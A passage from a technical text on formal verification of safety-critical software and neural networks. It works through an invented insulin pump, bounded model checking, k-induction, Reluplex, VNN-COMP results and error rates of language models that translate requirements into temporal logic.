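The last step is to scale the inputs. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives the example of a neural network that must keep a simulated car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The example assumes that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre, so the sensor reads at most 3.25. The network receives positions from −4 to 4 metres rescaled to the range 0 to 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The paper's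 tool converts the values automatically, so engineers can read and review the requirement in metres.

They also reduce the requirement on the whole car to one on the network alone. If x is the current reading, y the previous one and N(x, y) the network's change in velocity, the network must satisfy

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

One proof shows that any controller meeting this condition keeps the car on the road. A separate check shows that the trained network meets it.

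### Why perception is harder to specify

The inputs of the ACAS Xu networks also have a clear meaning. They include the distance to the other aircraft ρ, the angle to it θ, its relative heading ψ, and the two speeds. Each network gives a score to five possible pieces of advice, and the lowest score wins. One property in words is "If another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise 'clear of conflict'." In symbols, with feet, radians and feet per second, it is

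1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

An air safety expert can dispute every number in this property, and a tool can check whether a network satisfies it.

Nobody knows how to write a similar formula for "If there is a pedestrian in the picture, report a pedestrian," because it would have to define a pedestrian using the brightness values of thousands of pixels. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting proofs about meaningful quantities with proofs about a network's raw inputs. Their tool needs a formula to convert between those quantities and the inputs, which exists for a position in metres but not for a street scene.

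Developers often fall back on local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a particular image must not change the network's answer. For an image x₀ and a small number ε, it is

if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, then label(x) = label(x₀).

This property is precise enough for a proof, but it covers only images very close to the chosen ones. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left can change many pixels by more than ε. If the network misses the pedestrian in x₀, the property can still hold, because the network may miss the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images too.

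A property of the whole loop doesn't need to refer to pixels, for example "The car never comes within one metre of a pedestrian." The proof then needs an assumption about how reliably the network detects pedestrians, such as "It detects every pedestrian within 40 metres in at least one of any five consecutive frames." This assumption serves the same purpose as the 0.25-metre sensor error in the crosswind example, but it is much harder to justify, and the evidence for it has to come from tests.

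Developers can also compare the network with a trusted reference model. A network that detects pedestrians can be checked against their positions in a simulator, and a network that compresses a lookup table can be checked against the table. In both cases, any error in the reference will also be in the specification.

### Testing the specification

A formula can be wrong in ways that a proof will not reveal, so it needs its own tests. One common fault is vacuity, where a formula is true only because its condition never arises. If the pump's sensor reports at most 400 mg/dl, "Whenever glucose exceeds 500, sound an alarm" is true of a pump with no alarm. A tool can catch this by checking whether the condition arises in any trace.

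Implications can also leave the important case unconstrained. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes a requirement that allows manual override except when either of two conditions is active. A language model translated it as "If neither condition is active, override is permitted next." When one of the conditions is active, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits the override that the requirement forbids.

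Checking requirements together can reveal contradictions. Suppose a doctor adds "Above 250 mg/dl, deliver at least 2 units immediately." With 5.0 units on board, that dose would bring the total to 0.9 × 5.0 + 2 = 6.5, above the cap. An SMT solver can find such a case automatically, and the doctor must then decide which requirement to relax.

Seeded faults, or bugs inserted on purpose, show whether the specification can detect mistakes. A limiter that compares only the new dose with 6.0, and ignores the insulin already on board, should violate the cap. A limiter that always returns zero should pass the cap and fail the useful-dosing requirement. A driver that sends each command twice is a more revealing test. If I(n) is the software's own count of insulin, the formula still holds while the wearer receives double doses, so the specification has to refer to the insulin the pump delivers. To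 improve their formulas, Zhou and colleagues injected 882 faults for each patient scenario in simulation and used the traces that became hazardous to set the thresholds.

Domain experts who don't read logic can still judge examples that a tool generates from a formula. For the useful-dosing requirement, a tool might produce a trace in which glucose is 185 mg/dl and falling fast, and the pump violates the requirement by giving no insulin. A doctor would probably say this was correct, and the developer would then add to the requirement a condition that glucose is not falling.

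Examples also expose ambiguous wording. Saha and colleagues discuss the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there," which doesn't specify whether a robot may pass through AP2 before it reaches AP1. A tool can compare the formulas for the two readings and produce a route that only one of them allows. The person who wrote the instruction can then say whether that route is acceptable.

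### Translating requirements with language models

Language models can now draft formulas from ordinary English. The table shows how often the formulas were wrong in recent tests. The tests used different tasks and checking methods, so the rates can't be used to rank the models.

| Source | Task | Models | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements into LTL | Six, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 17–37% on the first try, depending on the model |
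| Ye and colleagues | Engineering requirements with units and deadlines into STL | Three, including Claude Opus 4.7 | 47–51%, judged by people |
| Saha and colleagues | Short robot instructions, with ambiguous ones removed, into LTL | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 together | 4% |
| Saha and colleagues | 106 sections of Virginia driving law into LTL | The same | 16% failed a check of one example each |
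| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | 112 aerospace requirements into LTL | GPT-4o, an older model | 56% |

Length and complexity seem to matter a great deal. The robot instructions average 9 words and the driving laws 273. Saha and colleagues asked for four independent drafts of each formula, and all four agreed in meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the laws. Their 16% figure comes from a limited check in which raters judged whether one trace that violated each formula also broke the law, so a formula could pass and still be wrong about other traces.

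A syntax checker would miss most of the errors. Among the faults that Newcomb and Ochoa counted, 2 were syntax errors, 32 were omissions of part of the requirement, and 23 were formulas that could be true when the system violated the requirement. A formula can also be accurate but useless. The system that Saha and colleagues built produced "Never drive aggressively" for a law that lists several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely, and so left all of that detail undefined.

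These tests used models that are no longer the strongest available, so current error rates may be lower, but a developer should still treat the output as a draft. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a fixed list of variables, because badly chosen ones often caused errors. The developer can then ask for several drafts and have a tool find traces on which they disagree. Saha and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 judge such traces, although it had also written some of the drafts. For a pump, it would be safer to have a doctor judge them. Even if all the drafts agree, someone still has to review the formula, because the drafts may all contain the same mistake.

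## Proving invariants of conventional code with bounded checks and induction

Once people have reviewed the formula, a developer can check the code against it. For the invented pump, the formula is the cap "always I(n) ≤ 6.0", and the code is the dose limiter. The check treats the neural network as a source of arbitrary numbers, so if the code passes, no sequence of proposals can push insulin on board above 6.0 units, however the network computes them.

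Three versions of the limiter show what the main methods can establish. In each, the wearer starts with no insulin on board, and the body model is still I(n+1) = 0.9 I(n) + d(n).

- The fixed limiter allows at most 1.0 unit per step.
- The adjusting limiter allows at most 1.0 unit or 6.0 − 0.9 I(n), whichever is smaller.
- The pausing limiter allows at most 1.0 unit, and no dose in the step after a dose.

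### Searching to a fixed depth

Bounded model checking turns the question "Can the system break the rule within k steps?" into a single formula. The formula describes the initial states, the transition relation (which states can follow which) and the violation. The tool writes out the transition relation once per step, with new variables each time, which engineers call unrolling to depth k. For the fixed limiter at depth 2, the formula requires all of these lines to be true together:

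I₀ = 0
I₁ = 0.9 I₀ + d₀ and 0 ≤ d₀ ≤ 1.0
I₂ = 0.9 I₁ + d₁ and 0 ≤ d₁ ≤ 1.0
I₁ > 6.0 or I₂ > 6.0

The tool passes the formula to a solver, which looks for values that make it true. A SAT solver works only with true-or-false variables, so a 64-bit number becomes 64 of them. An SMT solver can also handle numbers directly.

"Satisfiable" means that the solver found values that violate the invariant, a counterexample that the developer can replay step by step. "Unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists within k steps. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) adds a third possibility, that the solver runs out of time or memory and returns nothing.

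Under the fixed limiter, insulin on board rises fastest if the network requests a full unit at every step. It then reaches 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) units after n steps, which is 5.70 after eight steps and 6.13 after nine. A check to depth 8 therefore correctly passes, but it covers only the first 40 minutes of use, and a check to depth 9 finds the overdose.

### Checking the code itself

Equations like these describe a design, whereas CBMC, a widely used bounded model checker for C, checks the program itself. Its formula represents every number by its bits, so the check covers the arithmetic that the processor performs. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) demonstrates the difference with a short function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The function looks correct, but in about four milliseconds CBMC found the one input that breaks it, −2,147,483,648,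 whose positive counterpart doesn't fit in 32 bits. An earlier run without the overflow check printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" because the program contained nothing for CBMC to check.

The dose limiter can have a similar fault. A neural network can output NaN ("not a number"), which floating-point arithmetic produces for operations such as 0/0. Suppose the limiter delivers the cap if the proposal is greater than the cap, and otherwise delivers the proposal. It would pass NaN to the pump driver, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false. A check on the code that allows every bit pattern as a proposal can find this fault, but the equations above don't reveal it because they cover only ordinary numbers. The limiter's specification also assumes that the proposal is not negative, so some code has to replace negative proposals with zero first.

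The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, but the real loop might run longer. An unwinding assertion after the last copy checks that the loop has finished. If the assertion holds for every input, the copies cover everything the loop can do. If it fails, some input needs more copies and the result is inconclusive.

Kroening and colleagues apply this to a binary search of 16 elements, which needs at most five passes because each pass at least halves the range left to search. CBMC proves that five passes are enough and that the search never reads outside the array. The right unwinding setting in CBMC is 6, one more than the number of passes, because *What is loop unwinding?* explains that the setting counts tests of the loop's condition. Kroening and colleagues also give a program with an unbounded loop, in which CBMC finds no violation at a setting of 1 but finds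 one at 2.

A sufficient depth can also take too long to check. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe a checker for Rust that uses CBMC as its engine. They tried it on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which takes at most 93 passes on 64-bit numbers. A depth of 94 covers every case, but the check didn't finish within an hour.

### When a bounded check is enough

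Most control software also contains a loop that never ends. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software (extended version)* (2014) describes the usual structure as one large unbounded loop with bounded loops elsewhere. The pump's main loop reads the sensor and doses every five minutes for as long as the pump runs. An unwinding assertion on that loop would always fail, so engineers switch the assertion off, and the check can then find bugs but can't prove there are none.

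A bounded check can still prove an invariant if it reaches the completeness threshold, a depth beyond which no new violation can appear. A shortest path to a violation never repeats a state, so a depth equal to the number of states is always enough. However, *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* points out that this limit grows exponentially with the number of bits in the state. If the pump stores insulin on board in 32 bits, the limit is about 4.3 billion steps, and the formula would need a copy of the transition relation for each. If the software counts in whole hundredths of a unit, only the 601 values from 0.00 to 6.00 satisfy the cap, so any violation in the fixed or adjusting limiter must appear within 601 steps.

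Some tools distinguish complete from incomplete bounded checks in their output. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains that CPAchecker's bounded check returns FALSE if it finds a violation, TRUE if it has fully unrolled every loop without finding one, and UNKNOWN otherwise. An assessor who reads "success at depth 8" with no further argument should treat it as UNKNOWN.

### Proving the cap by induction

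Induction avoids the question of depth. For the adjusting limiter, it takes two checks:

1. At the start, I(0) = 0, which is within the cap.
2. Suppose that I(n) ≤ 6.0. The limiter ensures that d(n) ≤ 6.0 − 0.9 I(n), so I(n+1) = 0.9 I(n) + d(n) ≤ 6.0.

The second check covers every value of I(n) up to 6.0, whether or not the pump can reach it, so it applies to every step. The limiter can always meet the 6.0 limit because 0.9 I(n) is at most 5.4, which leaves room for at least 0.6 units.

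This argument uses only one fact about the limiter, its postcondition 0.9 I + d ≤ 6.0. A tool checks that the code meets the postcondition for every input, which is easy for a short function without loops, and the two lines above extend the result to unlimited use.

The same idea works for loops inside a program. The developer writes a loop invariant, and the tool checks that it holds on entry and that, if it holds before a pass through the loop, it still holds afterwards. With such an invariant, Kani verified the greatest-common-divisor function in about half a second, partly because it proved a weaker guarantee. The solver could not handle the natural guarantee that the result divides both inputs, so Delmas and colleagues proved only that the result is positive, which would also be true of a function that always returned 7.

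### When ordinary induction fails

The pausing limiter is also safe, because insulin on board never exceeds about 5.26 units even if the network requests as much as possible. But ordinary induction fails to prove the cap. The solver finds a state with 6.0 units on board and dosing allowed, from which a full dose leads to 5.4 + 1.0 = 6.4. The pump can never be in that state, since dosing is allowed only at the start or after a step in which insulin on board fell. Unlike a bounded check's counterexample, which begins in a real initial state, a failed inductive step can begin in any state, so the developer has to find out whether the pump can reach it.

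Looking back two steps solves the problem. Assume that I(n) and I(n+1) are both at most 6.0, and consider the next value:

- If the pump gives no dose in the second step, I(n+2) is at most 0.9 × 6.0 = 5.4.
- If it does give a dose, it gave none in the first step, so I(n+1) was at most 5.4 and I(n+2) is at most 0.9 × 5.4 + 1.0 = 5.86.

The proof also needs the first two values to satisfy the cap, and they do, because I(0) is 0 and I(1) is at most 1.0. This is 2-induction. In general, k-induction assumes k good states in a row and proves that the next is good, while a bounded check covers the first k states. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) credits the first version of k-induction to Sheeran and colleagues and describes how a tool can automate it by gradually increasing k. At each value, the tool looks for a violation, tests whether it has unrolled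 every loop completely, and tries the inductive step.

The alternative is to prove a stronger statement. For the pausing limiter, it is enough to add "Whenever dosing is allowed, insulin on board is at most 5.4." A full dose at 5.4 raises insulin on board to 5.86, and a step without a dose always brings it to 5.4 or less, so ordinary induction succeeds. People often have to think of such additions themselves, but *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) presents a tool that generates them automatically and keeps refining them while the proof runs.

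### What the proof assumes about the body and the arithmetic

The adjusting limiter's proof holds for any network, including a retrained one, but it depends on the wearer clearing insulin at least as fast as the software assumes. Suppose the wearer clears only 8% of the active insulin in each step while the software assumes 10%. If the network keeps requesting the maximum, the software's count settles at 6.0 units and the pump delivers 0.6 units per step. The true amount keeps rising towards 0.6 / 0.08 = 7.5 units, which is 25% above the cap, even though the limiter follows its specification exactly.

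Rounding can cause a smaller error of the same kind. If the software counts in whole hundredths of a unit and rounds 0.9 I down at each step, its count can fall below the true amount by up to about 0.09 units. The wearer could then have nearly 6.09 units on board when the software counts 6.00. Rounding up would prevent the count from falling below the true amount.

A check on the code alone would miss both errors, because the code contains only the software's count. The proof needs a second variable for the true amount. In GlucOS, the insulin system described earlier, Venugopalan and colleagues represented the wearer's actual glucose with a "ghost variable", which exists only for the prover, and assumed that the sensor reading stays within the manufacturer's error bounds. They then translated the verified code back into the app's language by hand, line by line, and wrote unit tests for each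 function to check that the two versions agree.

A fixed decay of 10% is also a crude model of a person. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) uses the Dalla Man model of patient physiology to study a controller that switches between preset insulin rates. A richer model is more realistic but makes the proof harder. A simple model can be good enough for a limiter if its decay rate is lower than that of any intended wearer, though the pump would then give some wearers less insulin than they could safely have.

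### Experience in industry

Amazon has the best-documented experience with ordinary C code. Chong and colleagues report that one full-time engineer and two interns took 24 weeks to specify and verify 171 functions that other programs call, in nine modules of a basic library. For each function they wrote a harness, which looks like a unit test but constrains the inputs only by stated assumptions. CBMC then checked for memory errors, arithmetic overflow and similar faults, with unwinding assertions enabled.

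The work uncovered 83 issues, of which Chong and colleagues rated two as high severity, 31 as medium and 50 as low. The team fixed them all. They also wrote many of the assumptions into the code as assertions so that ordinary tests would reveal callers that broke them, which exposed inconsistent test cases in a second library. Most of the proofs concern memory safety, though, and a memory-safe dose limiter could still calculate the wrong dose.

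Kani has since brought the method to Rust. Delmas and colleagues list eleven bugs that testing had missed in four products. One was in Amazon's code for a network protocol, in a function that calculates how many bytes fit into a packet. Random testing ran the function more than 16 million times without a failure, but Kani found the bug in 20 seconds. Another bug, in a time library that has flown on a Moon mission, was a minus sign that should have been a plus. It gave wrong results for negative durations of more than a century, and an existing test had the wrong answer as its expected result.

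The largest verification campaign so far covers Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program depends on. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) counts 33,955 functions in the library. A tool generated harnesses for 16,748 of them, and 11,970 passed. The other 4,778 failed because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing models of other code. Delmas and colleagues say the campaign verifies more than 16,000 harnesses per code change, but that figure includes the generated harnesses that failed. Counting hand-written harnesses as well, only 989 functions have a proof against a written contract (preconditions and postconditions), which Cook and colleagues consider the campaign's strongest guarantee.

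The campaign found no previously unknown memory vulnerability, which suggests that the library's existing tests were good. Bug counts from other projects may overstate how effective the method is because, as Delmas and colleagues acknowledge, most of the projects they studied had chosen to use Kani.

Language models now help write contracts. In the time library, an AI coding assistant drafted them under a researcher's direction, and Kani exposed problems with three. Someone still has to read each draft, because a contract that requires too little would pass Kani's check. Delmas and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to trust the drafts because Kani checks each one against the code, but this holds only for contracts that the code violates.

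Researchers have applied these methods to medical pumps for longer, mostly to models of the software. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, including three FDA researchers, described one example in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011). They started from the FDA's reference model of a pump that lets patients request extra pain relief, translated it by hand into a model checker's language, verified it, and generated C code from the verified model. They wrote the code connecting this to a real pump by hand and checked it only by testing. They also changed some requirements. One set a time limit for the pump's self-test, but the model had no details of the test, so they instead proved that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes too long.

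In 2013, Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues applied k-induction to models of the same kind of pump (*Compositional Verification of a Medical Device System*). When they gave the tool the whole model, it proved 12 of 19 properties in an hour. When they proved each component's requirements separately and then combined them, the analysis took 273 seconds. By the time of the paper, they had covered about 30% of the top-level software requirements.

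Their most instructive finding was a design flaw involving two components. One raised the "reservoir empty" alarm only during an infusion, and the other stopped the infusion only when it received an alarm. The pump therefore had to start infusing from an empty reservoir before the alarm could stop it. Each component met its own requirements, so checking them separately would not have revealed the flaw.

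### What to report with a bounded result

An assessor can judge a bounded result only if the developer states its limits. The limitations section that Cook and colleagues wrote is a good model. For a drug pump, the report should state:

- The properties checked, in words and as formulas, and how many there were. A run with nothing to check also succeeds.
- The depth, in units that make sense outside the tool. For the pump's main loop, eight steps are 40 minutes of use, while a CBMC setting of 8 allows only seven passes through a loop.
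- Why that depth is enough. The reason can be that the unwinding assertions passed, that the depth reaches a completeness threshold, or that an inductive proof covers later steps. If there is no such reason, the report should call the result a search for bugs.
- The model of the environment, including the initial states, the decay rate, the sensor error, the rounding and every restriction on inputs. Contradictory restrictions leave no inputs to check, so every property passes.
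- The version and settings of the checker and the solver. In their June 2026 paper, Cook and colleagues wrote that Kani could not yet prove that a loop finishes. The July paper by Delmas and colleagues describes a version that can. For a limiter this matters, because one that never finishes never delivers insulin.
- The code left out, such as drivers, functions replaced by simplified stand-ins, and checks that timed out. Chong and colleagues, for example, excluded functions that run concurrently, which accounted for 2% of the calls from the product they cared about.

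Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, suggest how to fit this into the documents that medical device makers already keep. They propose a register of every assumption behind the proofs, and they would list unproved properties and unmet assumptions in the risk file at release. Monitors would then check those assumptions during use. The paper has no results from a finished device, and some contributors work for a company that sells formal verification. The register is still worth adopting because it gives the assessor a list of claims to challenge, starting with the 10% decay rate.

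## Proving properties of a neural network

The cap on insulin holds whatever the network proposes, but meeting the requirement for useful doses depends on the network. For the invented pump, it would be enough to prove that the network proposes at least 0.5 units whenever glucose is above 180 mg/dl and not falling, and insulin on board is below 2.0 units. Under those conditions, the adjusting limiter passes any proposal up to 1.0 unit, so the dose would reach the wearer.

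### Why methods for ordinary code struggle

As code, a neural network is simple. It has no unbounded loops and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. In the networks that researchers verify most often, the only other operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each ReLU works like an if-statement, either passing its input on (active) or outputting zero (inactive). Once the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear function, which a solver handles easily. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Ordinary programs also contain many branches, but programmers divide the code into functions and can write a contract for each. Nobody knows what contract a unit in the middle of a network should satisfy, so a proof usually has to deal with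 the network as a whole.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, even when the property consists only of linear limits on the inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because it only takes one run of the network. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

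1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The value for each clause is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 otherwise. Another layer adds up these values, and extra units force each input to be close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach the number of clauses could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. This is a worst-case result, and many real networks are much easier.

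### Exact encodings

An exact method describes every ReLU without approximation. For an SMT solver, r = ReLU(z) becomes

(z ≥ 0 and r = z) or (z < 0 and r = 0).

The tool combines constraints for the network's weighted sums, the permitted inputs and the negation of the property, then searches for values that satisfy them all. As in bounded model checking, "unsatisfiable" means no counterexample exists.

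A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, needs a different form. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·b, r ≤ z − l·(1 − b), with b = 0 or 1.

Setting b to 1 forces r to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces r to be zero.

Either way, the solver may still have to check an enormous number of combinations. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, with a limit of four hours for each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three.

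### Interval and linear bounds

A faster approach is to calculate limits on what each unit can output. Consider a network with two units,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and the claim that y is at most 1.5. The claim is true, since y is just the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1.

Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and upper bound for each value in the network. Each unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the result is inconclusive. It isn't a counterexample, because no input produces 2. The upper bound is too high because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that x and −x cannot both be 1.

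Linear bounds keep track of that fact. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end points. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the claim in one step. The same line appears in the mixed-integer encoding if b may take any value from 0 to 1.

### Branch and bound

Interval bounds can prove the claim too, if the tool first splits the inputs at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs zero and y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit outputs zero and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every permitted input, so the claim holds.

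In branch and bound, the tool calculates bounds. Where they are inconclusive, it splits the inputs or fixes one unit as active or inactive, then tries again on each part. In the worst case it has to check every combination of states, but good bounds can settle large groups of combinations together.

Linear bounds also need splitting once a network is slightly more complicated. Take

w = y − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(−x − 0.5)

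and the claim that w is at most 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, but over the whole range linear bounds prove only that w is at most 1. After a split at zero, consider x from 0 to 1. There y equals x, and the last unit is inactive. The remaining unit, ReLU(x − 0.5), never falls below the line a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives w ≤ x ≤ 1, which is still inconclusive. A slope of 0.5 gives w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the claim. The other half works the same way.

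The strongest tools automate these steps. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes, splits where necessary, and runs most of the work on graphics processors. For smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer solver, which takes l and u from the bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It calculates linear bounds with optimised slopes but never splits, and it proved 54 ACAS Xu properties, while the best tools proved 139.

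### The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017

ACAS Xu originally took its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults at inputs between the simulated ones.

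Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex, a solver for such networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. After five repairs of the same unit, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. It also tightens bounds as it runs, and after it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether the rest were active or inactive. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds to answer each of the eight questions that the general solvers had failed to answer.

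The researchers then checked ten more demanding properties. These are five of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
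| If the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The other five properties held. The 35 counterexamples in the second row led to no repairs. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was wrong. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real defect, since the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

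Proof time grew steeply with the range of inputs covered. For one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when every input value shifts by up to 0.01, and four hours for shifts of up to 0.1.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, all of which the organisers run on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026, the competition grew to eleven teams with 13 tools, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

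ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Three tools decided all 186 of its instances within the 116-second limit for each, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 instances, or 94%. The table gives its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
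|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
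| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A developer shouldn't read 94% as the chance of proving a property of a new product, because the tiny sentence classifier accounts for almost a third of all instances. Also, some people who proposed benchmarks simplified their networks so the tools could handle them, while others removed the easiest properties to make the test harder.

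The difficulty of proving a property of a ReLU network depends on how many units could be either active or inactive for the permitted inputs. The number of parameters does not predict the difficulty very well. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the table but left many properties of the small transformers undecided. Some of the large network's properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units in a known state. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more units that could be in either state, which makes the same property harder to prove.

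Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness around chosen pictures. A developer of a dosing network would learn more from Collins Aerospace's benchmark, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components. Besides robustness, its properties include monotonicity (shifting the inputs in one direction must move the prediction in the expected direction) and if-then rules (if the inputs lie in given ranges, the prediction must lie in a given range). The requirement that the pump's network propose at least 0.5 units is such a rule. Seven tools decided all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

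The tools can give wrong answers. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with no penalties. A false "proved" is hard to catch because the organisers usually notice it only when another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, far more than any other entrant. But the proposers had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

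### What remains unproved for large models

No one has proved, in the competition or elsewhere, that a full-size vision model finds every pedestrian or that a large language model never recommends an overdose.

The object-detection benchmark indicates how limited current proofs are. It uses a version of the detector YOLO with a much smaller core network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after a small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. Like other proofs of local robustness, these proofs do not cover new scenes.

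Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then classify less accurately. In one benchmark using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of 8/255, which are still small, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

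Transformers, the design behind large language models, are even harder to verify. They multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, so splitting each unit into two linear cases no longer gives an exact answer. The transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one, and allows input changes of only 1/255. These networks classify about 60% of images correctly.

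The competition's language benchmark tests only a small classifier, not a language model. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier reads. One version of the classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the proposers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The tools check whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof therefore doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes, although some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence.

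A developer who wants to use a large model in a dosing system therefore has to prove properties of another component, such as a dose limiter, or accept weaker evidence about the model, such as a statistical bound from random samples.

### From the network to the whole loop

All of these are open-loop properties, which relate a network's inputs to its outputs at a single moment. A closed-loop property concerns what happens over time when the network controls a vehicle or treats a patient, for example "The wearer's glucose never falls below 70 mg/dl." Each decision changes the inputs to the next one, so a series of individually reasonable decisions can still end badly. A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the vehicle or the patient.

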